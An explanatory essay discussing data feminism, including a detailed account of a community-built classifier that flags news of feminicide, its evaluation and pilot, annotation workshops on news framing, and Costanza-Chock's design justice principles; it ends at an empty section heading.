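A much older case is *The Red Record* (1895), in which the journalist Ida B. Wells tabulated lynchings in the United States by the offence that each mob alleged. She showed that in most cases the mob had not alleged rape, although white defenders of lynching usually described it as a punishment for rape. She also investigated individual accusations and found many of them false. She took her figures from the *Chicago Tribune*, a white newspaper, so that nobody could accuse her of making them up. Counterdata can therefore come from existing records, when someone uses them to answer a question that their keepers did not want to ask.

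But volunteers and journalists can seldom count everything. The news organisation ProPublica tried to identify the estimated 700 to 900 American women who died from causes related to pregnancy or birth in 2016. By 2019 it had found 140, at most a fifth of them. Such a list can show who some of the women were and what went wrong in their care, but not whether the death rate is rising or falling, because that requires counting every death in every state, year after year. In 2018 Congress passed a law that provided money for this. The best outcome for a counterdata project is often for an institution to take over the counting.

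D'Ignazio and Klein themselves have doubts about using data as proof. The people who lived along that road in Detroit already knew that drivers were killing their children. The proof was for officials, who can always ask for more. Figures about a group's suffering can also make the group look helpless, which is why Kimberly Seals Allers, who campaigns on Black mothers' health, dislikes much of the coverage of maternal deaths. She built an app, Irth, where parents review the care they got from particular hospitals and doctors so that others can choose better ones. Being counted can itself be dangerous, which D'Ignazio and Klein call the paradox of exposure.

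### Why give priority to some people's knowledge?

The fifth principle bears most directly on participation. The argument for it runs through several chapters of the book, and a reader can reconstruct it in four steps:

1. All knowledge comes from somewhere.
2. The people who design data systems occupy a narrow range of positions, so they tend to miss the same things.
3. Pooling what people know from different positions gives fuller knowledge than any one position can.
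4. So the designers should pool perspectives, and should give priority to local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge.

The first premise is Haraway's idea of situated knowledge, which few people would reject in this mild form. D'Ignazio and Klein say plainly that pluralism does not give every claim equal weight.

In support of the second premise, they report that women held 26 per cent of American computing jobs in 2018, and made up 15 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 per cent at Google. They call the result a privilege hazard, meaning that people who are well served by the world are bad at noticing when it fails others. Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American student at MIT, found that face-analysis software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. That experience led her and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to test three commercial systems, which misclassified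 darker-skinned women up to 44 times as often as lighter-skinned men. But ignorance explains only some failures. Target's statistician knew what he was building, because the marketing department had asked him to detect pregnancies that customers might want to keep private. A team with more women on it might have built the same thing. D'Ignazio and Klein would largely agree, since they regard a more representative workforce as superficial unless the institution changes too.

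A dispute about evictions supports the third premise well. The Eviction Lab at Princeton University, run by the sociologist Matthew Desmond, wanted to build a national database and asked for records from the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, a collective in the San Francisco Bay Area. The collective asked how the lab would protect tenants' privacy and keep the data away from landlords. Instead of continuing the conversation, the lab bought records from a property data broker. People from the collective and allied groups later wrote that local organisations had found three times as many evictions in California as the lab's data showed, and the lab acknowledges on its website that its Californian figures are too low. Desmond argues that anyone comparing Chicago with Boston needs figures compiled in the same way in both cities. He has a point, because even an excellent count in San Francisco provides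 no information about Chicago. But the lab could have used good local counts to estimate how far the broker's records fell short, which would have improved the national figures too.

So far the argument supports pooling people's perspectives, but not giving anyone's priority. If six people see a collision from six corners of a junction, a police officer will learn more by interviewing all six than by interviewing only the bus driver. But if the cyclist and the driver disagree, the officer needs a further reason to believe the cyclist. D'Ignazio and Klein draw on several reasons for giving some perspectives priority, without always distinguishing them.

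One possible reason is that the cyclist had a better view. D'Ignazio and Klein believe that people with direct experience of inequality know better than the two of them what to do next, and they cite the Black feminist scholar Jennifer Nash on the "epistemic advantage" of marginalised people. This is standpoint theory, which researchers can partly test. Whether it holds seems to depend on the question. Renu knows things about her own household that the ministry's designers overlooked, but she can't know from experience how many other women have the same trouble. And Erin Simpson, a political scientist, was able to explain what was wrong with the Nigerian kidnapping figures because she knew how the database worked.

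Or perhaps nobody has asked the cyclist yet. The designers' perspective is already in the system, so an hour with an evicted tenant will probably teach them more than another hour with a colleague, even if tenants know no more about housing than anyone else. This is a good reason to talk to tenants first, but it doesn't help designers decide whom to believe when a tenant's account conflicts with someone else's.

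People who will bear the consequences of a system arguably deserve more say in decisions about it, but that is no reason to think their beliefs are more accurate. Tenants, for example, could be entitled to keep their addresses out of a national database even if the lab knows far more than they do about eviction rates.

The principle's wording partly obscures the role of power. A San Francisco landlord also has local and experiential knowledge of evictions, possibly a great deal of it, but D'Ignazio and Klein obviously don't mean that landlords should get priority. They are concerned that tenants have less power, so the case for priority has to rest on the connection between power and knowledge, or on fairness, and not on the value of local experience as such.

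### Their claims about AI in 2024

*Data Feminism* came out in March 2020. By May 2024, Klein and D'Ignazio thought corporations had almost completely captured the field of AI. They called both predictive and generative AI "status quo machines" because models learn from the past, including its racism and sexism, and because models that generate text favour the most probable output, whereas feminists have often learned more from outliers.

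The first reason is strong for systems that rank people. Klein and D'Ignazio discuss software that American landlords use to screen tenants, which relies on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. A landlord who follows its ratings will tend to turn away people whom earlier landlords and the police have already treated badly. The second reason was too simple even in 2024. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and the software can choose a less likely one. Developers also train models further by rewarding some answers over others, which can move the output far from what was typical of the original training text. What a model writes therefore depends a good deal on what the company rewards, which supports Klein and D'Ignazio's argument about corporate power better than their point about statistics does.

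D'Ignazio and Klein did think people could put these models to better use. They drew on the media theorist Wendy Chun, who points out that climate models predict a bad future so that people will prevent it. By the same reasoning, a model's biased output is evidence of something to fix. They also cited work led by Wonyoung So, which used algorithms to compare ways of closing the wealth gap between Black and white American families.

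Klein and D'Ignazio also argued that large models left little room for small communities. Before anyone can adapt such a model to a task, someone has to train it on an enormous amount of text, and few organisations have the data and computing power to do that. Small groups could hardly take part in that stage, whereas D'Ignazio and feminist activists had been able to design a classifier for news of feminicide together. As a way forward, Klein and D'Ignazio pointed to a project led by Maria Antoniak, which asked pregnant people and healthcare providers what they hoped and feared from a chatbot about pregnancy before anyone had built one. The project was right to consult people first, and it produced a set of values to guide later work, but no company has to follow them. Klein and D'Ignazio's argument was also mainly about who can make a large model. A group that could never train one might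 still adapt one that somebody else has released, though it would inherit choices it had no part in making.

### Three objections

In a 2022 commentary, *Taking a Critical Look at the Critical Turn in Data Science*, Zhasmina Tacheva accepted that feminist work on data was badly needed, but argued that a Western feminist lens limits the problems scholars notice and therefore the solutions they consider. Tacheva proposed a transnational feminism with particular attention to women of colour and people in non-Western countries. Renu's case suggests what a Western lens could miss. Her trouble involves a husband who migrated for work, a shared phone and a national identity system, none of which an American account of race and gender would bring to mind.

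D'Ignazio and Klein acknowledged in 2020 that their focus on gender and race reflected their location in the United States. The book also includes projects from Mexico and Brazil and a worldwide atlas of environmental conflicts, and the 2024 paper draws on Latin American abortion movements and on Indigenous feminists who regard body and land as one connected system. Adding cases from other countries answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't let people there supply the main concepts. The account of power at the centre of both works still comes from Crenshaw, Collins and other Black feminists writing about the United States. Klein and D'Ignazio chose this account because it connects personal experience with the structure of a society, but Tacheva could reply that other traditions also make that connection.

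In May 2026, LaTeX Ninja, a sympathetic blogger on computing in the humanities, made a more practical criticism in *Why the Digital Humanities Haven't Embraced Data Feminism*. The post describes an "implementation gap": the principles are clear and memorable, but so broad that turning them into research decisions takes more time than most projects have. The blogger also thinks many scholars wrongly assume that data feminism concerns only projects about women. This is one scholar's impression of one field, and the criticism is a little unfair to the book, which contains usable procedures. One is the data biography, devised by the data scientist Heather Krause, in which an analyst records where a dataset came from, who collected it, when, how and why. D'Ignazio and Klein also set numerical targets for whose work they would discuss, and had a research assistant audit the manuscript twice.

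The book is less helpful when its principles compete. If the tenants' group with the eviction classifier had money for only 40 hours of work, it might have to choose between paying the volunteers who label articles (the seventh principle), interviewing evicted families about what counts as an eviction (the fifth), and documenting which districts the newspapers ignore (the sixth). The list of principles includes no guidance on which to drop.

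Another worry is that people with a political commitment will find what they hope to find. Alberto Cairo, who writes about data visualisation, asked whether ordinary readers of Periscopic's gun deaths graphic would realise that professionals had shaped the data to support a cause. D'Ignazio and Klein reply that every chart involves such shaping. In 2012 the *New York Times* drew two accurate graphs of the same American jobs report, one showing unemployment falling, as a Democrat might see it, and the other showing it still high after three years, as a Republican might. D'Ignazio and Klein conclude that analysts should disclose their methods and their own position, and bring in people whom research usually leaves out. Following Harding, they think this makes the results more objective. They disclose their own position by introducing themselves as straight, white and middle-class.

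The reply shows that plain charts persuade people too, but it doesn't show that open commitment is harmless. One of the book's examples suggests that it can do harm. The example uses a study of more than 45,000 people who were in New York City jails for the first time. White people were more likely to get a mental health diagnosis, and Black and Latino people were more likely to end up in solitary confinement. D'Ignazio and Klein reasonably reject the title "Mental Health in Jail" for a chart of the diagnoses because it hides the main finding. They prefer "Racism in Jail", with a subtitle about white people getting more mental health services. However, the researchers attributed part of the gap to differences in diagnosis before people were jailed. D'Ignazio and Klein answer that structural racism is responsible either way. They may be right, but an official choosing between retraining jail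 doctors and paying for clinics in poor neighbourhoods needs to know how much of the gap arises in jail, and the title mentions only the jail. The subtitle also refers to services, while the bars show diagnoses. Wells was at least as committed as D'Ignazio and Klein, but she chose figures that her opponents could not easily dismiss.

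## How a community-built classifier works: finding news of feminicide

Activists in many countries now count killings of women much as Wells counted lynchings, by going through newspapers. Femicide is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Latin American feminists introduced the word "feminicide" to include the state's role in these deaths, through negligence or complicity. Suresh (2023), in *Context and Participation in Machine Learning*, reports that eighteen countries had made it a crime, but that official figures were still incomplete, rarely updated and hard to obtain.

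An activist typically searches online news or uses Google Alerts, a free service that emails links to new articles containing chosen words. She has to read many irrelevant articles, often about other violent crimes. When she finds a report of a killing to record, she copies the details into a spreadsheet one field at a time. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* describes this work as emotionally draining and often voluntary.

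Data Against Feminicide, which began around 2020, tries to reduce the labour. D'Ignazio's lab at MIT set up the project with the Latin American Initiative for Open Data and Feminicidio Uruguay, whose creator, Helena Suárez Val, has recorded killings from the news for over ten years. The project keeps no database of its own. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that the project's researchers first interviewed ten activist groups, for 77 to 115 minutes each, and that two groups then became design partners.

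### Why the activists refused full automation

The researchers had imagined software that would find each case, verify it and enter it in the database. The activists turned this down for two reasons, D'Ignazio told MIT News in 2024. They saw themselves as witnesses to these deaths and considered witnessing part of the work, even though it was painful. They also wanted a person to make the final decision about whether a killing was a feminicide, because laws and activist groups define the word differently.

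A software designer might have thought of the second reason alone. One group might count a woman shot by a drug gang, while another counts only women killed by partners and relatives, and a fully automatic system would have to choose between them. The first reason is harder for an outsider to guess, and someone who measured success in hours saved would have treated the reading as waste. The activists found it exhausting to read article after article about the same death and were glad to have help with that, but they still wanted to read about each woman.

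D'Ignazio (2024), in *Counting Feminicide*, calls the activists' approach restorative/transformative data science. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, summarise its two aims. The restorative aim is to deal with the immediate consequences of violence by helping the people affected to heal and restoring dignity and rights. The transformative aim is to dismantle, over a much longer time, the conditions that keep producing the violence. A record with a woman's name in it can serve the restorative aim even if no official ever reads it. A national total is more useful for the transformative aim, since it can show that the deaths are not isolated crimes. The two aims help explain why the activists would not treat their spreadsheets simply as input for statistics, though a project's effect on society is harder to judge than its help to a family.

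### From a search to an email

The team built two tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places, dates, ages and any words an activist chooses, so that she can find the details in an article quickly. The other is the email alert system, which contains the classifier. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, in *News as Data for Activists*, describe how it works:

1. A group sets up a project by choosing keywords, a language, a region and how often it wants results.
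2. Every day the software runs the group's query on several news services. The main one is Media Cloud, an academic archive that collects stories from more than 60,000 online sources. The others are Google Alerts and NewsCatcher, which charges a fee.
3. The software downloads each matching page and extracts the text of the article and its publication date.
4. A classifier gives the text a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be relevant to the group.
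5. The software keeps the article if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.75 unless someone changes it.
6. Another program picks out the people, dates and ages in the text, because activists look for these when they review an article.
7. The software groups articles that seem to be about the same event, by comparing their titles, publication dates and the names and other details in them.
8. The group gets an email with links to the new articles, and can also look at past results on a website.

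An activist then reads the articles and decides what to record. The system resembles the Google Alerts that many groups already used, but it covers more sources and filters the results. The activists also supplied lists of news sites they checked by hand, and the team added these to Media Cloud. The additions mattered because local papers, which other news services often leave out, report more killings than national ones and in more detail.

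The classifier is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. A basic version for text gives each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of relevant articles and negative if it is typical of irrelevant ones. The software adds the weights of the words in an article to a fixed starting number, then converts the total, *z*, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

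Suppose the starting number is −2 and, using invented weights, "murdered" adds 1.2, "stabbed" 0.8 and "ex-husband" 1.5. An article needs a total of about 1.1 to reach the threshold score of 0.75. An article with all three words has a total of 1.5 and a score of 0.82, so the software keeps it. A review of a crime novel might contain "murdered" and also "novel", which has a weight of −1.4. Its total would be −2.2 and its score 0.10, so the software would discard it.

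A model this simple can learn from few examples. The team trained the default English model on 399 articles that it collected and labelled with Women Count USA, a group that records feminicides across the United States. It trained the Spanish model on 424 articles, working with Feminicidio Uruguay. A volunteer group could label that many articles in a few weeks, though the work would be hard.

A threshold of 0.75 is fairly strict. The imaginary tenants' group looking for evictions had good reason to choose a low threshold, since a useless article took up only a couple of minutes of a volunteer's time. Here a false alarm often means reading about another violent death, so the case for a high threshold is stronger. But a high threshold also makes the software discard more articles about women whom nobody else is counting.

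Bhargava and colleagues logged the flow of stories in two projects. Women Count USA chose a very broad query, which matched about 15,000 stories a day in Media Cloud and a few hundred more in NewsCatcher. The system passed on 0.94 per cent of what it collected, or about 141 stories a day from Media Cloud alone. Mumalá, a group in Argentina, searched far fewer sources and got about 800 stories a day, of which the system passed on 9 per cent, or 72. The broad American query probably let in far more unrelated news, so its lower percentage doesn't show that the English classifier was better or stricter.

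These percentages don't measure precision or recall either. To measure those, someone would have to read a day's stories, including the 14,859 that the system discarded.

### What a test on 74 articles can show

Before the trial with activists, the team tested its models on labelled articles. Suresh reports accuracy of 84.8 per cent for the English model and 81.6 per cent for the Spanish one. These figures come from cross-validation, in which researchers divide the articles into five parts, train the model on four and test it on the fifth, repeating this until they have tested it on every part. Dogan reports a separate test on 74 articles that the model had not seen, with 81 per cent accuracy and 93 per cent recall.

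An accuracy of 81 per cent on 74 articles means that the model got 60 right. With so few articles, the true accuracy could be anywhere between about 71 and 88 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). The recall figure is less certain still because it depends only on the relevant articles. If there were 30 of these, for example, the model found 28, and its true recall could be anywhere from about 79 to 98 per cent. The test is good evidence that the model had learned something useful, but it was too small to detect slight differences in accuracy between models.

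The test also differed from the real task in its share of relevant articles. If 30 of the 74 articles were relevant and the model missed 2 of them, its other 12 mistakes must have been false alarms among the 44 irrelevant articles, a rate of 27 per cent. At that rate, an American query matching 15,000 mostly irrelevant stories a day would produce around 4,000 alerts, but the actual number was about 141. The strict threshold probably explains some of the difference, and most stories matched by a broad query are probably easier to reject than the crime reports used in training. If the team measured the 93 per cent recall at a lower threshold, recall in daily use was below 93 per cent. The test alone was therefore a poor guide to what activists would receive.

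### The 2021 pilot

In the spring of 2021, seven groups used the tools for eight weeks. Four were in the United States, two in Argentina and one in Uruguay. They had a joint introduction, a focus group halfway through, a survey every week and a final meeting with the researchers. The survey asked how far they agreed that the tools had made finding and recording cases that week easier or less taxing, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Dogan gives these averages:

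| What the group recorded | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls (one group) | 2.55 |
| Black women killed in encounters with police (one group) | 2.75 |
| Feminicides of Black women (one group) | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a country or region (four groups) | 3.86 |

The four groups with a general focus found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported 38 cases in one week, from sources she had never seen before. Mujeres de Negro Rosario, a group in Argentina, said the tool saved time and reduced emotional strain.

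The Sovereign Bodies Institute, which records missing and murdered Indigenous women, girls and two-spirit people, found that the tool added to its work. Most of the articles were irrelevant, and one activist was reading more of them than before. The African American Policy Forum, which records police violence against Black women, also got hardly any articles it could use. Adding search terms to their queries had not helped either group. Black Femicide US did better, with about four in ten of its articles relevant, and it kept using the system despite its low average score.

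The survey scores are weak evidence on their own. Each of the three low scores comes from a single group over eight weeks, and Dogan doesn't report how many answers each is based on. The question also covered "the tools" together, and all the groups found the browser extension helpful, so the alerts alone might have scored lower. But the scores are consistent with what the groups said in the surveys and focus groups, and the difference between the two kinds of group is large enough to need an explanation.

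Precision can differ between groups partly because some of them record rarer cases. Suppose the system sends out 100 articles, of which 80 report feminicides and 5 are about Black women killed by police. The same articles give a precision of 80 per cent for a group that records every feminicide and 5 per cent for the African American Policy Forum, which records the police killings. Even a perfect detector of feminicide would have sent the Forum mostly irrelevant articles.

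Dogan also suggests that too few of the training articles were about Black and Indigenous women, and that the search query may have missed relevant articles. Journalists don't always report these deaths, and when they do, they write about them differently. According to Suresh, reports of police killings often blame the victim, and reports about Indigenous women often leave out that they were Indigenous. When that word is missing, a classifier can't use it to recognise a relevant article. Articles about trans women often describe them as men, and a model trained on such articles could learn the mistake.

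Some reports never reached the classifier. Many Indigenous news outlets in the United States publish their papers as PDF files, which Media Cloud could not process. Bhargava and colleagues found that other Black and Indigenous outlets published through Facebook or text-message groups, or not online at all. Training the classifier better would not recover these reports. The activists already knew that the press neglected the women they were recording, and the pilot showed that an alert system relying on the same press would miss their cases.

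### Two models in place of one

The team agreed with the Sovereign Bodies Institute and the African American Policy Forum to build new models for them. The original model had learned from articles about feminicide as relevant examples and articles mostly about other crimes as irrelevant ones. For the second version, the two groups supplied the relevant articles from their own databases. An article now counted as relevant if the group would record it, whether or not it fit a general definition of feminicide.

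The second version could identify only the broad subject. For the African American Policy Forum, it mostly returned stories about police killing Black men or investigating violence committed by others. For the Sovereign Bodies Institute, it returned news about the issue, such as the creation of a task force, rather than reports on a particular woman. The irrelevant examples probably caused this, because nearly all the training articles that mentioned police violence were relevant. The model could therefore do well in training just by detecting police violence, without learning anything about the victim.

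The third version therefore needed irrelevant examples that looked much more like the relevant ones. The team collected the previous model's false alarms and took stories about police killings of Black men from existing datasets, including those of the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*.

The team also divided the task between two models. For police killings, Bhargava and colleagues trained one model on all the articles to recognise police violence. They trained another on the police violence articles alone, to separate feminicides from other cases. They call the combination a hybrid model. A simple way to combine the two scores would be to multiply them, as in this invented example:

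| Article | Score for police violence | Score for feminicide | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police shoot a man | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A husband kills his wife, and police investigate | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Police shoot a woman | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Only the last article passes the threshold of 0.75. A single model trained on a few hundred articles tends to put most of its weight on the words that separate police violence from everything else, since these are the most useful. The second model in the hybrid is trained only on articles about police violence, so those words don't help it, and it relies instead on what the articles say about the person who died.

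*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes an evaluation that combined measurements, closer reading of the results and the groups' own judgement. Bhargava and colleagues report that in early use, the new models returned "a much higher fraction of relevant results" than the general one, but they don't give the fraction. This improvement is encouraging and expected given the method, but the new models had better examples as well as a new structure, so it can't be credited to the two-model design alone.

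The hybrid also doesn't do quite what the African American Policy Forum needs. The team labelled articles for police violence and for feminicide but not for race, which most articles didn't make clear. The model therefore looks for women killed by police, and an activist still has to find out which of them were Black. Suresh acknowledges that without race labels the team couldn't measure how well the model worked for Black women.

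### What the activists contributed

The activists improved the system by contributing news sources, labelled articles and the idea of grouping reports of the same death, and by stopping the researchers from automating the whole job. Their complaints also exposed a failure that the accuracy figures did not show. That is weaker evidence for designing with activists than it seems, because an ordinary trial with users might have exposed the same failure. The Sovereign Bodies Institute would presumably have noticed that its alerts were irrelevant whoever had built the system. Joint design probably mattered more afterwards, when the team went back and built models for two small groups instead of stopping with the four that were already satisfied.

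None of the project's studies compares the system with one built without activists. A fair comparison would use the same news sources and type of model, but have outsiders label 400 articles from a written definition. Activists would then judge the results of both systems without knowing which was which. Researchers could also compare the system with Google Alerts, which many groups already used, or with a current general-purpose language model given the group's definition in plain words. Such a test could show how much the activists' labels improve the results. It would be less useful for assessing their refusal of full automation, because that decision was about the work's purpose.

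Bhargava and colleagues counted 26 groups that had set up almost 100 projects, which together processed around 100,000 stories a day. The system depended on Media Cloud, which broke down for long periods in late 2021 and early 2022. Users received no alerts for more than three months, and many gradually stopped using the system. The activists could not have repaired it themselves because the servers belonged to the research team. Bhargava and colleagues regarded the outage as an ethical problem as well as a technical one, since the groups had come to rely on the alerts.

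The project has since expanded to other languages. Ars Electronica, an arts organisation that recognised the project, reports in *Honorary Mention* that five Brazilian groups annotated articles and tried out models, and that work with Femicide Count Kenya will produce a model for Swahili.

### Annotating how the news describes a killing

In late 2024 the team turned to a different problem, which was that news reports of feminicide often blame the victim or excuse the killer. The researchers wondered whether software could help journalists write better reports, or help activists hold newspapers to account. A model would first need examples of good and bad reporting. Gao and colleagues describe how 79 people from 35 countries, many of them activists and journalists, helped create those examples between December 2024 and October 2025.

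The team drafted a list of labels from existing guidelines for journalists. Good practices included naming the killer as the one who acted and giving readers a helpline number. Bad practices included using sensational language and quoting neighbours who called the killer a good father. At a first online workshop, 50 people labelled one to three articles each in small groups and argued about the labels. In conventional annotation, workers have no say in the labels they apply.

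The list changed a good deal as a result. Participants pointed out that photographs can do as much harm as words, so the team extended the task to images. They added a label for passive constructions that hide the killer, which are common in Spanish-language reporting. They also found a problem with the Spanish translation. The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and this had been translated as *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse killing women.

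Other disagreements had no simple solution. Guidelines and newsrooms differ over whether to name the victim. Some publish names to honour the dead and make them more than a statistic, while Korean media usually leave them out to protect families. For Apache people and for Aboriginal groups in Australia, naming the dead can be deeply disrespectful. The workshop participants disagreed about printing the crime's exact location. Activists can use it to map killings, but one participant later pointed out that readers who see the name of a poor neighbourhood may conclude that everyone there is violent.

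The team responded by holding separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and in English, with 14, and divided participants into small groups by country or region. In one Spanish-speaking group, a participant had labelled a phrase in a Cuban report, which said a woman was killed with "several machete blows", as sensational. After others explained that newspapers tend to dwell on such weapons when the people involved are poor, she thought the phrase also deserved the label "othering", for language that marks a community as alien. The Mexican group noticed that an article called the victim an escort but described the suspect first as a "client" and then, more respectably, as a "banker". They asked for labels for how reporters describe the killer.

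Gao and colleagues call the result a "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that a group negotiates for a particular context and that is consistent enough for building technology. Participants need only agree that the labels will do for the purpose, even if they don't believe them to be the only correct ones. This worked better in Spanish, because most of those participants came from Latin America and knew each other's laws and newspapers fairly well. Agreement was harder to reach among the English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language coverage in her region is usually more progressive than Arabic coverage, so anyone who read only the English would be misled.

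The participants who reached agreement also had a lot in common already, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminism reduced friction. An editor who thinks a crime report should simply repeat what the police said would probably have objected to several of the labels. The study therefore doesn't show that the method can settle disputes between opponents. Gao and colleagues also don't report how often two people gave the same article the same labels. Two of the participants have since proposed to study the disagreements.

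Twenty-eight people continued annotating at home, with a group chat and a weekly video call for support. They each labelled between 1 and 60 articles, or 15.5 on average, producing about 434 sets of labels. The first workshop was unpaid. For later ones, the team paid participants $60 and discussion leaders $100. Home annotators got $40, plus between $50 and $150 if they labelled at least five articles. Someone who labelled 60 articles could therefore earn at most $190, or about $3.17 an article, compared with $40 for someone who labelled only one. The researchers chose this arrangement to avoid rewarding only volume. Some payments arrived late because the universities had no good way to send money to so many countries, and researchers sometimes had to advance the money themselves.

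The participants had no say in these rates. The researchers considered asking them but decided not to burden them with a question they could do little about, given the budget and the universities' rules. That may have been considerate, but pay is one of the first things most workers would want to discuss, and the researchers could have shown participants the budget and asked how to divide it. Feedback on pay was mostly positive, although Gao and colleagues recognise that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

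The workshops did not produce a tool, and some participants doubted that they should, worrying that AI would make reporting more uniform and less humane, or introduce errors. One hoped that working on the dataset would teach people to read the news so critically that nobody would need the software. Gao and colleagues are still testing what models can do with the labels.

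## Costanza-Chock: design led by the people it affects

In June 2017 Sasha Costanza-Chock, a media scholar who then taught at MIT, was queuing for airport security in Detroit. Costanza-Chock is nonbinary and trans, and expected the body scanner to pick them out. It did. Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* (2020) begins with this incident, which went as follows:

1. The traveller steps into the machine and raises their arms. An officer looks at them and presses a blue button for male or a pink one for female.
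2. The machine uses millimetre waves to measure the contours of the body.
3. Software compares those contours with a statistical norm for the sex that the officer chose.
4. If part of the body differs too much from the norm, a screen shows a generic human outline with that part in bright yellow.
5. An officer searches the traveller by hand. The rules called for an officer of the gender that the traveller presented.

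The software highlights Costanza-Chock's groin if the officer presses "female" and their chest if the officer presses "male". In Detroit the officer pressed "female". A male officer then said he would do the search, but a female colleague stopped him and asked Costanza-Chock which officer they preferred. Costanza-Chock preferred neither, but the procedure did not allow for that.

Several separate decisions led to this: to give the screen two buttons, to sort the reference bodies into two groups with a norm for each, to count an unusual shape as a possible hidden object, and to write a search rule that recognised two kinds of traveller. The people who made these decisions need not have wished trans travellers any harm, and perhaps none of them thought about them at all.

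A more accurate sensor would not prevent the false alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software lets a chest differ from the male norm by 2 centimetres, and a traveller's differs by 5. A sensor with an error of up to 1 centimetre reads between 4 and 6, and one ten times as accurate reads between 4.9 and 5.1. Both sensors measure the body correctly, and both set off the alarm because their readings exceed the limit. The engineers could raise the limit to 6 centimetres, but then anyone could hide something 5 centimetres thick. They could add a third button, but it would need a third norm, and nonbinary people have no typical shape. A machine that could tell metal or plastic from flesh might need no norm for bodies, and so no buttons. But nobody will pay for that machine until they regard the present one as faulty, and it works well enough for most of the people who test and buy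 it.

Besides trans travellers, airport screening serves several other groups badly. Costanza-Chock cites reporting on invasive searches of Black women's hair, and research on how airport security treats Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads. People with prostheses also set off alarms. Costanza-Chock points out that, as a white American with a job at MIT, they risked embarrassment but not detention or deportation.

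### Ten principles from Detroit

Costanza-Chock tentatively defines design justice as a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups of people, and especially how it reproduces or challenges the matrix of domination. The term also refers to a community of practitioners who want a fairer distribution of those benefits and burdens, a meaningful say in design decisions for more people, and recognition for design traditions outside the profession.

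They did not invent the term and give that community the credit for its main ideas. Design Justice Network's *Principles for Design Justice* records that 30 people met on 21 June 2015 at the Allied Media Conference, a yearly gathering of activists and media makers in Detroit. They wanted to distinguish design justice from design with good intentions, which they thought could still do harm. They started with three recent projects from the city, including the EMPWR coat, a coat for homeless people that turns into a sleeping bag. Organisers revised the resulting draft and in 2018 published ten principles, which say roughly this:

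1. Use design to sustain and heal communities, and to seek freedom from oppression.
2. Put the voices of the people whom a design directly affects at the centre.
3. Give a design's effect on the community priority over the designer's intentions.
4. Expect change to come out of an accountable and accessible process, rather than at the end of one.
5. Treat the designer as a facilitator, not an expert.
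6. Treat everyone as an expert on their own experience.
7. Share design knowledge and tools with the community.
8. Work towards lasting results that the community leads and controls.
9. Look for solutions that exploit nobody and that reconnect people with the earth and each other.
10. Before designing anything new, find out what already works locally.

About 300 people and organisations had signed the principles when the book came out. Allied Media Projects' *Design Justice Network* later reported over 2,700. Signing is easy, so the number is better evidence of the principles' appeal than of how many people follow them.

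The eighth principle is much more demanding than the second. A company can put people's voices at the centre of a workshop and still make every decision itself, but not if the community controls the result. The second and third principles can also conflict. Costanza-Chock concedes that a very inclusive project may produce something useless and a closed one something people love, and doesn't think anyone can fully resolve this conflict.

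### Who designs, for whom, and with what values

The book's argument starts with the fact that Black women held just 3 per cent of American computer programming jobs, and Latinas 2 per cent. Costanza-Chock wants companies to hire more widely but doubts that this alone will change much. They cite a 1987 study in which designers of educational software assumed that the child using it was a boy unless told otherwise, and later research in which designers from marginalised groups made similar assumptions. A company also has good reason to design for its most profitable customers, whoever it employs.

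Ordinary testing can make this worse. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps whichever does better. Costanza-Chock discusses the choice of language on an American website. In an invented example, each version gets 1,000 visitors, of whom 900 speak English and 100 speak only Spanish.

| | English speakers who sign up | Spanish speakers who sign up | Total |
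|---|---|---|---|
| Page opens in English | 810 | 20 | 830 |
| Page first asks for a language | 720 | 80 | 800 |

The company keeps the English page. Most of the Spanish speakers leave, so the next test includes fewer of them and is even more likely to favour English. Costanza-Chock proposes comparing results for different groups, including combinations such as Black women. In this test, the comparison would show that asking visitors to choose a language reduces sign-ups by a ninth among English speakers and quadruples them among Spanish speakers. The company might still choose the English page, but it would know that it was losing Spanish speakers by doing so.

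Designers also build values into what a product lets people do. In February 2017 Costanza-Chock helped organise a protest in Boston for queer, trans and immigrant rights, which drew over 1,000 people after less than a week's preparation. Facebook was excellent for publicising the protest, but it gave the organisers no way to message everyone who had come and invite them to the next one. They could only pay Facebook to show their posts to more people. Software for professional campaigners lets organisers message everyone who attended, but few people use such software. Costanza-Chock thinks the large platforms lack this feature because their designers work on capturing attention and selling it.

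Costanza-Chock also criticises the usual tests for algorithmic fairness. To test software that recommends students for admission, an auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and check whether the recommendations match. Costanza-Chock would also test combinations of characteristics, but objects that even a perfect score only shows equal treatment of people whom society has treated unequally. They would first ask what a just intake of students looks like and then set the software to produce it, perhaps to make up for past exclusion. They admit that this would often break American anti-discrimination law. In this example, the algorithm's designers debate and decide what outcome is just, which is odd for a book about community control.

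Someone also has to decide what the problem is, often before any community member arrives. Costanza-Chock imagines a fishing community whose water is polluted by a petrochemical plant upstream. A design team could make filters, or it could help the community force the plant to stop. A team that came to design filters will probably not consider the second option. Costanza-Chock cares about where design happens for similar reasons. Hackathons and makerspaces often reproduce the inequalities of the technology industry, and Costanza-Chock wants them to have closer ties to social movements.

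### TXTMob and Twitter

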